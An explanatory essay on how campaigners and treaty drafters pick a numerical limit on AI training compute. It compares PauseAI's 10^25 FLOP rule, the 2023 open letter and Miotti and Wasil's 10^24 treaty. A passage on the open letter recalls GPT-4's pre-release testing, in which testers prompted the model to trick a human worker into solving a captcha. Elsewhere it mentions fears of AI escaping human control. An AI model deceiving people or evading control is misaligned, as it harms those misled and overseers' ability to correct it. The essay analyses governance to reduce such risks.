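# How advocates choose the level of a hard cap on AI training compute

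## What a training-compute cap limits and how its number can be wrong

A training-compute cap is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone from training an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation. Developers train modern AI systems by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on specialised chips, and systems trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Some campaigners and treaty drafters want to limit computation because they fear that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Between 2023 and 2026 they proposed caps ranging from about 10^23 to about 10^27 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

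A legal cap would forbid AI training above a set amount of computation. No experiment has found the amount at which training becomes dangerous, so every drafter has had to choose the limit some other way.

### What the number counts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training takes so many that writers use powers of ten; 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. People often confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026,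 spells out FLOPs as operations "per second", although the thresholds it compares are totals.

Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the large first stage, the model learns general knowledge from a big, varied dataset. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task, or by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

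There is no agreed standard for which of this compute to count. Published estimates usually cover the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and post-training, according to the law-journal article. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance a model before release, including generating synthetic data. California's frontier AI law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Two caps with the same number can therefore forbid different models. The difference is small as long as post-training uses little compute compared with pre-training, as it did when the article appeared.

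Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of treaty proposals, that researchers also disagree about inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs. A single answer takes very little computation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can in time use far more on answers than its developer used on training. A cap on training compute does not limit inference.

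### From FLOP to chips and days

The H100, an Nvidia chip made for AI work, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. One can recover that figure from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which puts 10^24 FLOP at 730 days on 16 of the chips. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.) A thousand H100s at full speed do 10^18 FLOP/s. For a run of 10^25 FLOP this gives:

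10^25 FLOP ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The same division works across the whole range of proposed caps. The last column is based on MIRI's estimate that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. It assumes a constant price per operation, which is crude but good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Training compute | 1,000 H100s at full speed | 100,000 H100s at full speed | Rough cost |
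|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 28 hours | 17 minutes | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 3 hours | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 116 days | 28 hours | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 years | 12 days | $100 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 116 days | $1 billion |

Real clusters are slower than this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and faults interrupt long runs. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a cluster sustains. At 50 per cent utilisation the 116 days become 231, and at 30 per cent they become 386. An inspector who knows only that 1,000 H100s ran for 116 days can conclude that the run used at most 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure may be half that or less.

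### Caps and triggers

A hard cap makes it illegal to train with more than a certain amount of compute. Governments have so far preferred triggers, which keep training legal but impose duties such as testing or reporting above a set level.

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties at 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also sets its threshold at 10^26. It requires developers above the threshold to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, with extra duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. New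 York's RAISE Act ended up with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to CSIS.

These state laws still stood in late 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the California and New York laws with a newer one in Illinois and describes all of them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal officials have tried to displace state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal trigger at 10^26 too, according to the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

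None of these laws forbids a company that meets its duties from training a model, even with 10^27 FLOP. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers apply to the provider and the sale of the model, while the training run remains lawful. Ideas circulating for the next US Congress include outright bans on superintelligence, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though the firm doubts that a divided government will agree on much quickly.

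A trigger and a cap serve different purposes, so a trigger shouldn't be read as a cautious version of a cap. A trigger set too low makes some developers do paperwork for harmless models. If it is set too high, a regulator may still catch models that fall below it; the European Commission, for example, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk by its own decision. The law-journal article recommends compute thresholds as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. A hard cap involves no further scrutiny, so it relies on the number much more heavily than most of the academic case for compute thresholds supports.

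A trigger meant to single out the few most advanced models has to rise as the field grows. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that pace frontier compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the European trigger within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall, if it moves at all, because better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute that the ability requires.

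### Why advocates count compute at all

Advocates worry about what models can do, and MIRI says it would ideally limit capabilities directly. But nobody can establish what a model can do until it exists, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. The tests are also weak. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science, and they cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A bad result is not conclusive either, because a model that answers hard biology questions cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon.

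A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, which makes it hard to exceed the cap by accident. Outsiders can check the total too, because training on this scale needs large numbers of chips from a supply chain with few firms, and inspectors can monitor chips without understanding the model. Because FLOP cost money, a high enough cap does not affect students, hobbyists or small firms.

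A cap on training compute is useful only if compute is related to ability. The main evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured by training many models of different sizes. These laws relate training compute, model size and the amount of data to the model's loss, which is a measure of its error. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Loss falls so smoothly as compute rises that companies forecast a large model's loss by training a few small ones. But the forecast doesn't show whether a model with a given loss can plan a cyberattack or do the work of an AI researcher. To predict that, somebody has to tie loss to a benchmark and then show that the benchmark matches ability in the real world, and MIRI calls this last step notoriously difficult.

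Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, scores jumped well above chance, and they kept rising with scale. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual improvement that a finer measure would reveal. They may be right, but this is of limited help to people drafting a cap, because for many dangerous tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Drafters could use a finer measure to anticipate a jump only if someone had chosen the right one beforehand.

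Scaling laws also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, but both change in practice. MIRI, though it supports caps, concludes that the laws cannot yet forecast what a given number of FLOP will achieve across the whole field. Every number in this debate is therefore best treated as a judgement under uncertainty, even if its exponent looks exact.

### Too high and too low

If a cap is too high, a developer can lawfully train the system it was meant to prevent. If it is too low, it forbids harmless and useful work, for example in medicine. MIRI favours a strict limit but accepts that a low threshold could leave a huge amount of value unused.

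An accident, possibly an irreversible one, may reveal that a cap is too high, but no such event reveals that a cap is too low, because the harmless models it rules out are never built or tested. The partial exception is a cap below the compute used to train existing models. Their record is evidence about what lies above the cap, though only for the methods that produced them. Advocates of low caps argue that a government can raise a limit that proves too strict but may have no way to take back a dangerous system. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it always favours a lower number, so it can't determine where to set the cap. A strict cap also means giving up benefits every year it stays in force.

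The same cap can block harmless models and allow dangerous ones, because compute tracks ability only roughly. A large model trained on poor data may be harmless, while a small one trained on excellent data may be dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised the problem of small models when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that a rule covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Raising the cap allows more dangerous models, and lowering it blocks more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, drafters need other provisions, such as exemptions for particular uses or controls on research into better algorithms. MIRI's draft includes both.

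Drafters have used three methods to choose the level. One is to anchor the cap at or near the training compute of a known model, reasoning that the world has lived with that model and can judge it. Another is to estimate how much compute a dangerous system would need and forbid training beyond that. The third is to add a safety margin, setting the cap some factor below the level they think is dangerous in case the estimate is wrong or soon goes out of date.

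## GPT-4 as the limit: the 2023 open letter and PauseAI's 10^25 FLOP

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known attempt to tie a limit to an existing model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the most capable language model on the market. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one.

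The letter contains no FLOP figure, and nobody outside OpenAI could have supplied an exact one because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute or its number of parameters, the values in a model that training sets. "More powerful" was also ambiguous, since it could mean having more parameters than GPT-4, using more training compute, or scoring higher on tests, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

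The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, responds to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It says that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs "exceeding some threshold", but it does not specify the threshold. It also describes the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which could be yet another test.

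GPT-4 as the limit was probably good enough for a voluntary six-month pause. The institute was addressing what it called a very small pool of actors, and a company with a frontier model would know whether its next one was bigger. A treaty is harder because an inspector has to apply the limit to a company that does not want to stop.

### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI, a campaign movement founded by Joep Meindertsma, turned the letter's phrase into a criterion that an inspector could try to apply. In a joint essay, Barten and Meindertsma argued for a pause, pointing out that leaders in science, industry and government had come to recognise a risk of human extinction from AI. PauseAI goes further than the institute, demanding a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a pause with no end date.

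The version of the proposal dated 9 October 2024 still had GPT-4 in its headline. In it, PauseAI (2024) defined a system "more powerful than GPT-4" as one that meets any of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it;
- its capabilities are expected to exceed those of GPT-4.

The treaty would permit such a system only if its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI doesn't think anyone knows how to do that yet, and accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case the ban would be permanent. In practice the rule is a hard cap with an exception that nobody can currently meet. PauseAI would also require the agency to approve new training runs above a suggested threshold of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the level in the ban.

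PauseAI explains why it uses several tests in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. Better data, better training methods or cleverer use of a finished model can make a small model dangerous, and the capability test is meant to catch such models. PauseAI also wanted to avoid defining "narrow" and "general" AI. It does not want to stop medical image classifiers, and it expects nearly all narrow systems to be small enough to fall outside the limits. But it worries that a large narrow system might pick up general abilities, such as a video model good enough to make a film about an AI planning a successful takeover.

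The three tests can disagree about the same model. Simple arithmetic connects the first two. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Two of the six go on the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. So for a standard language model:

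training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A slightly larger model trained on fewer tokens would exceed the parameter limit but not the compute limit. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B exceeds only the compute limit. It has 405 billion parameters, less than half the parameter limit, but Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

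Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. A hypothetical model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute limit. The model would still be illegal if idle parameters count toward the parameter limit, which PauseAI doesn't specify.

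| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Over 10^12 parameters? | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Better than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Unknown | Yes | No, by definition |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 4.05 × 10^11 | 3.8 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | No | Yes | Depends on the benchmark |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.2 × 10^10 | 7.9 × 10^24 (Epoch AI) | No | No | Depends on the benchmark |
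| Invented mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^24 | Yes, if idle parameters count | No | Depends on the benchmark |

The capability test is the hardest to apply. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but when Epoch estimated its compute using only its scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), the result was 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice as much. The model would fall under a 10^25 FLOP cap but might fail a test based on its scores.

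PauseAI admits that a cap on capabilities is "tricky" to enforce, because developers can't easily predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, honestly expecting it to be worse than GPT-4, but the model turns out to be at least as good. The rule depends on expected capabilities, so the company arguably hasn't broken it. A hostile company could also lie about what it expected. An agency could more easily enforce limits on parameter count and compute, because developers set both before training. Of the two, the compute limit has mattered more for the large models whose figures are public.

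### Estimating GPT-4's compute

If 10^25 FLOP is supposed to stand for GPT-4, it should be close to what GPT-4 used. OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database, covers the common case in which a developer leaves compute out of its papers. Where Epoch knows a model's parameter count and the size of its dataset, it can use the formula above. For GPT-4 it worked from the training hardware and the length of the run:

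training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The inputs in widest circulation, which OpenAI has not confirmed, are about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at about a third of their peak speed. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, this gives:

25,000 × (3.1 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

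Epoch's estimate is also 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An error in any one input changes the result proportionally, so if OpenAI had used half as many chips as Epoch assumed, the figure would be about 10^25. Epoch labels the estimate "low-precision". It labels nine other models in the same list, including Llama 3.1-405B, "high-precision" because their developers released more information.

Figures from Inflection AI, an American start-up, provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate. The company reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's figure. But it had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for an older and weaker model, Inflection-2, and Epoch assumed that the newer one used at least as much. If that assumption and the 40 per cent figure are both right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about a fifth above Epoch's figure,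 a small gap for estimates of this kind.

PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP is a little under half the central estimate for GPT-4's training compute. PauseAI advertises the rule as a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it would also bar OpenAI from repeating the GPT-4 training run. Nine other models on Epoch's list have estimates of at least 10^25 FLOP but below GPT-4's. They include Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, and the two Inflection models, both estimated at exactly 10^25.

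PauseAI doesn't explain how it chose 10^25 FLOP. It may have rounded GPT-4's compute to the nearest power of ten, or it may have borrowed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Either way, the limit is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. PauseAI doesn't present this gap as a safety margin, and it is too small to give much protection, since the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

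Outside estimates are even less reliable for models whose developers release almost nothing about them. For many of these models, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then reads off a value for the unknown model. Its estimate is the median of these values. To test the method, Epoch removed known models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-v2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24.

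Errors of this size matter a lot near a legal limit. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated 10th-to-90th percentile ranges of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^25 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. PauseAI's limit is at the bottom of the range for GPT-4o and the top of the range for GPT-4o mini. A regulator could not convict anyone on estimates like these and would need the developer's own records or logs from the chips.

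### The case for a known model

GPT-4 is attractive as a limit because it already exists. Researchers can test it, and by October 2024 the public had used it for nineteen months without a catastrophe. Estimates of the compute at which danger begins have no comparable record to support them. The argument was much weaker in March 2023, when the institute first used GPT-4 as its reference point. The model was then at the frontier of existing models and had been on sale for just over a week. The FAQs even cite it as a source of concern, since OpenAI's own pre-release report described testers prompting GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

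A limit at the frontier also required no one to give up an existing model. The institute stressed that it did not want to ban the use of systems already on the market. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at that level would have blocked only models that were not yet finished. Governments generally find it easier to prevent something than to take it away afterwards.

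Simplicity matters a lot in a campaign. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand that it can defend. Anyone who has used ChatGPT has some idea of what GPT-4 is like, but almost nobody has an intuition for 10^25 FLOP or could say why the cap should be 10^25 rather than 10^24.

PauseAI also borrows an argument about timing from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that when you don't know the deadline, you should act as if it were the earliest one possible. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and PauseAI thinks the chance of catastrophe is already high enough to justify a pause. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but it doesn't help much in choosing the level of the cap, because someone worried enough about the earliest deadline could use it to defend a limit at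 GPT-3 instead.

### The case against

The main trouble with anchoring is that a harmless model does not show how much more compute would make one harmful. GPT-4's record suggests that 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with the methods of the time and the uses people found for the model, did not produce a catastrophe. The record would be the same if danger began at twice that compute or at a thousand times that compute.

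Under this method, once a newer model has been out for a year without disaster, it is as good an anchor as GPT-4 was. Campaigners who started in 2025 could have used the same reasoning to pick GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. So the level depends largely on when the campaign began. If campaigners had kept moving the anchor up to the latest apparently safe model, they would have stopped only when one turned out to be unsafe.

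Critics of an unconditional pause prefer a conditional one, with restrictions that begin when tests find a particular dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend a conditional treaty. (One of those colleagues is Barten, who wrote the essay with Meindertsma.) PauseAI replies that relying entirely on tests is not enough, which is fair given how immature the tests are. This supports having a compute limit, but it gives a drafter no reason to choose GPT-4's compute over some other amount.

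A limit based on GPT-4 wouldn't cover all of the institute's own examples of harm either. In its FAQs, the institute mentions researchers who showed in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons. That is a specialised system, of the kind PauseAI expects to be small enough to fall outside its rules.

Tan, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that PauseAI began when companies were improving models by training them with more compute, whereas more and more of the gains now come from compute used when the model is run. If so, a developer could train a model within the cap and get much better results from it by using more compute on each answer, and people's experience with GPT-4 in 2023 would be a poor guide to what that model could do.

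The evidence on whether training runs have stopped growing is mixed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch attributed this largely to market pressure and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs. Tan's objection seems strongest for models just under the cap. It is not a reason to expect models above the cap to be safe.

### How the anchor aged

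In March 2023 a limit at GPT-4's scale would have affected a few companies. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch believed another 22 models were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. It describes the 33 models as "at the scale of GPT-4", which rounds GPT-4's training compute to 10^25 FLOP, as PauseAI did.

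The total is uncertain because Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, with fourteen rated low-precision and ten speculative. For most of the speculative ones, Epoch gives no figure and infers the scale from the model's performance and the amount of hardware the developer owns. It also counts a model and its later variants once. The nine high-precision estimates alone would still show that GPT-4's scale had become ordinary for large developers.

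GPT-4's own training run took about three months, if the reported inputs are right. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest AI data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose, in a passage that PauseAI quotes, warns that unless a pause also covers hardware research, the computation a chip delivers per dollar will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a decade, computation would be 16 times cheaper, and a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $600,000. More companies could then afford such runs, and inspectors would have more sites to watch, even if the treaty's cap stayed the same. PauseAI also expects training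 to get cheaper, which is partly why it wants limits on better chips and on the publication of better training methods.

Epoch AI has written that anyone who sets a fixed threshold must either let it cover a growing number of models or raise it. Supporters of a cap may want it to cover all those models, but leaving the number unchanged then changes what they are asking for. A limit of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have frozen the industry roughly where it was, while the same limit in 2026 would forbid companies to train replacements for models they already sell. PauseAI can defend that if it thinks those models are dangerous, but it can no longer argue that the limit takes nothing away from companies.

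### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to "frontier AI"

PauseAI has gradually dropped GPT-4 from its wording. Its page on what could go wrong with a pause already included the three tests by May 2024, and its October 2024 proposal kept them unchanged. A version dated 4 February 2025, preserved on an unofficial mirror of PauseAI's site, asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and did not mention GPT-4 in the headline (PauseAI, 2025).

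The limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP stayed but were now part of a definition of "general AI models". The third condition became an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was still the reference point, though it was no longer named.

The new condition is easier to check than "capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4", since anyone can run the exam on a finished model. However, a developer still has to predict the score before training, and a high score on a knowledge exam is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The headline also no longer matched the conditions, because by February 2025 a model could exceed 10^25 FLOP without being among the most powerful in the world.

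PauseAI revised the proposal again in 2026. A third-party research site quotes passages from a version dated 5 April (PauseAI, 2026), which named the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency and suggested letting a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it is safe. None of the quoted passages includes a FLOP figure. The latest version confirmed on PauseAI's own site to contain the 10^25 limit dates from October 2024, and it is uncertain whether the limit was still official policy in late 2026.

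By May 2026, PauseAI's *Theory of Change* summarized the movement's demand as a call to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, so this wording on its own sets no fixed level. Read literally, it would stop development at the level of the best models when the treaty came into force, and the best models in 2026 were already far above GPT-4. If PauseAI still means 10^25 FLOP, it is asking companies to return to a much lower level.

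The Future of Life Institute moved further from using GPT-4 as the limit than PauseAI did. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The institute's summary of the statement names neither a reference model nor an amount of compute, so anyone turning it into a treaty would have to choose the compute limit.

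## The treaty drafts of 2023: limits from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Long before the institute's statement on superintelligence, other campaigners had written treaties with compute limits. Andrea Miotti, of the start-up Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, and his colleague Akash Wasil first published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* in the autumn of 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. It is a full legal text in fourteen articles that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

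### What the draft treaty would forbid

States that joined would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to follow safeguards such as information security, outside audits and forecasts of a model's dangerous capabilities. The draft would also ban human-level AI and anything beyond it, whatever the compute. Yearly conferences would review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

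The ban goes beyond training and would require states to stop anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times the limit. The draft has no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, and its customers would have had to stop using it. The Future of Life Institute had promised a few months earlier that its pause would not affect products already on the market.

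The lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP, would cover some very small projects. A single H100 at full speed reaches it in under 12 days, which costs around $1,000 at MIRI's rate. An outside audit would almost certainly cost more than the training. Smaller versions of GPT-3 needed about twenty times the threshold before they could do arithmetic. Miotti doesn't explain why regulation should start at this level.

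Article I defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because these are much faster to work with, though less precise. The H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers, and its 32-bit peak is about a fifteenth of that. The draft has no rule for converting between formats, so under a literal reading, a run that used only 16-bit arithmetic would count as using no FLOP.

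A sensible agency would convert between precisions, perhaps by number of bits, so that two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation. GPT-4's total would then fall to about 10^25, still ten times the cap. But a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could do twice as many operations within the same limit. The draft also bases its thresholds on the compute "required to develop" a system, but doesn't specify whether this includes trial runs and post-training.

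### Five reasons for 10^24

The treaty text does not explain its choice of numbers. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a policy paper for the British summit, defends the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, but with an exemption that the treaty text lacks. It proposes that governments found a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only organisation allowed to train above the cap. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would revise the cap, study how to control advanced systems and maintain a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models in an emergency.

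Miotti and Wasil give five main reasons for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Only the comparison with ChatGPT points to a particular amount of compute, and none of the five rules out 10^23 or 10^25.

They describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". ChatGPT is a service, and by October 2023 it ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for subscribers. OpenAI had published the training compute of neither. It had published enough about GPT-3, their predecessor, to calculate a total. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula from the previous section gives:

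6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-3.5's training compute probably lies between GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, a seventyfold range. A cap of 10^24 is a reasonable round number for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the nearest power of ten is 10^25, which is PauseAI's limit. Miotti and Wasil's comparison to ChatGPT therefore supports 10^24 only if "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5, and they don't explain why that model should set the limit.

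*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) has a similar problem. It suggests 10^24 FLOP as appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models", but the leading frontier model of the time had used about 21 times as much.

Miotti and Wasil next draw on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 compared the processing power of computers with that of the human brain and extrapolated a date for AGI in the 2020s. They infer that AI systems already use "human-level amounts of computing power". But Moravec estimated processing speed, whereas the cap limits total computation. Converting one to the other requires an estimate of how many seconds of brain-speed computation it would take to train a human-level system, which Miotti and Wasil don't attempt.

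They also point to GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI reported that it reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 88th on the LSAT, which American law schools use for admission, and the 99th on the verbal part of the SAT. If these scores are alarming, they are a reason to put the cap below GPT-4's training compute, which a cap of 10^25, 10^24 or 10^23 FLOP would do. The scores also provide little evidence about the kind of ability that Miotti and Wasil fear, such as escaping human control.

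Expert forecasts are their fourth consideration. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought human-level intelligence could emerge within two to three years. These are dates, and a date becomes an amount of compute only with an assumption about how fast training runs grow. At the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth of that period, starting from GPT-4 in 2023, the forecasts give:

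| Forecast | Years from 2023 | Growth in compute | Largest runs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2 to 3 | 16 to 125 times | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Legg | 5 | 1,000 to 3,000 times | 2 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^28 FLOP |

This calculation is crude, since AGI might need less compute than the largest run of its day or might arrive through a change of method. But it shows that short timelines alone don't justify a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If anything, they suggest a danger level hundreds or thousands of times higher, so anyone who wants that cap has to argue for a large safety margin.

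Finally, Miotti and Wasil correctly observe that most AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level would therefore leave most of the field alone. But a cap of 10^25 would affect even less of the field, so the observation can't be a reason to prefer the lower number. It could be a reason to prefer 10^24 to 10^23 if many useful projects fell between the two, but Miotti and Wasil don't say how many do.

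The cap is also harder to enforce because it is low. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that cloud-computing companies could do much of the enforcement, and cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. But a run of 10^24 FLOP was well short of the state of the art even then, and thousands of companies can afford the million dollars or so that it costs.

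### The missing margin

Miotti and Wasil write that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. If that is right, GPT-4 was safe in this respect, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP was at least 21 times below the dangerous level. A margin like that may be sensible, because new algorithms, as they mention, keep making models more powerful at the same compute, and nobody knew where the danger began. But those reasons would also support a margin of 2 or 200, and Miotti and Wasil don't present 10^24 as containing a margin or defend its size.

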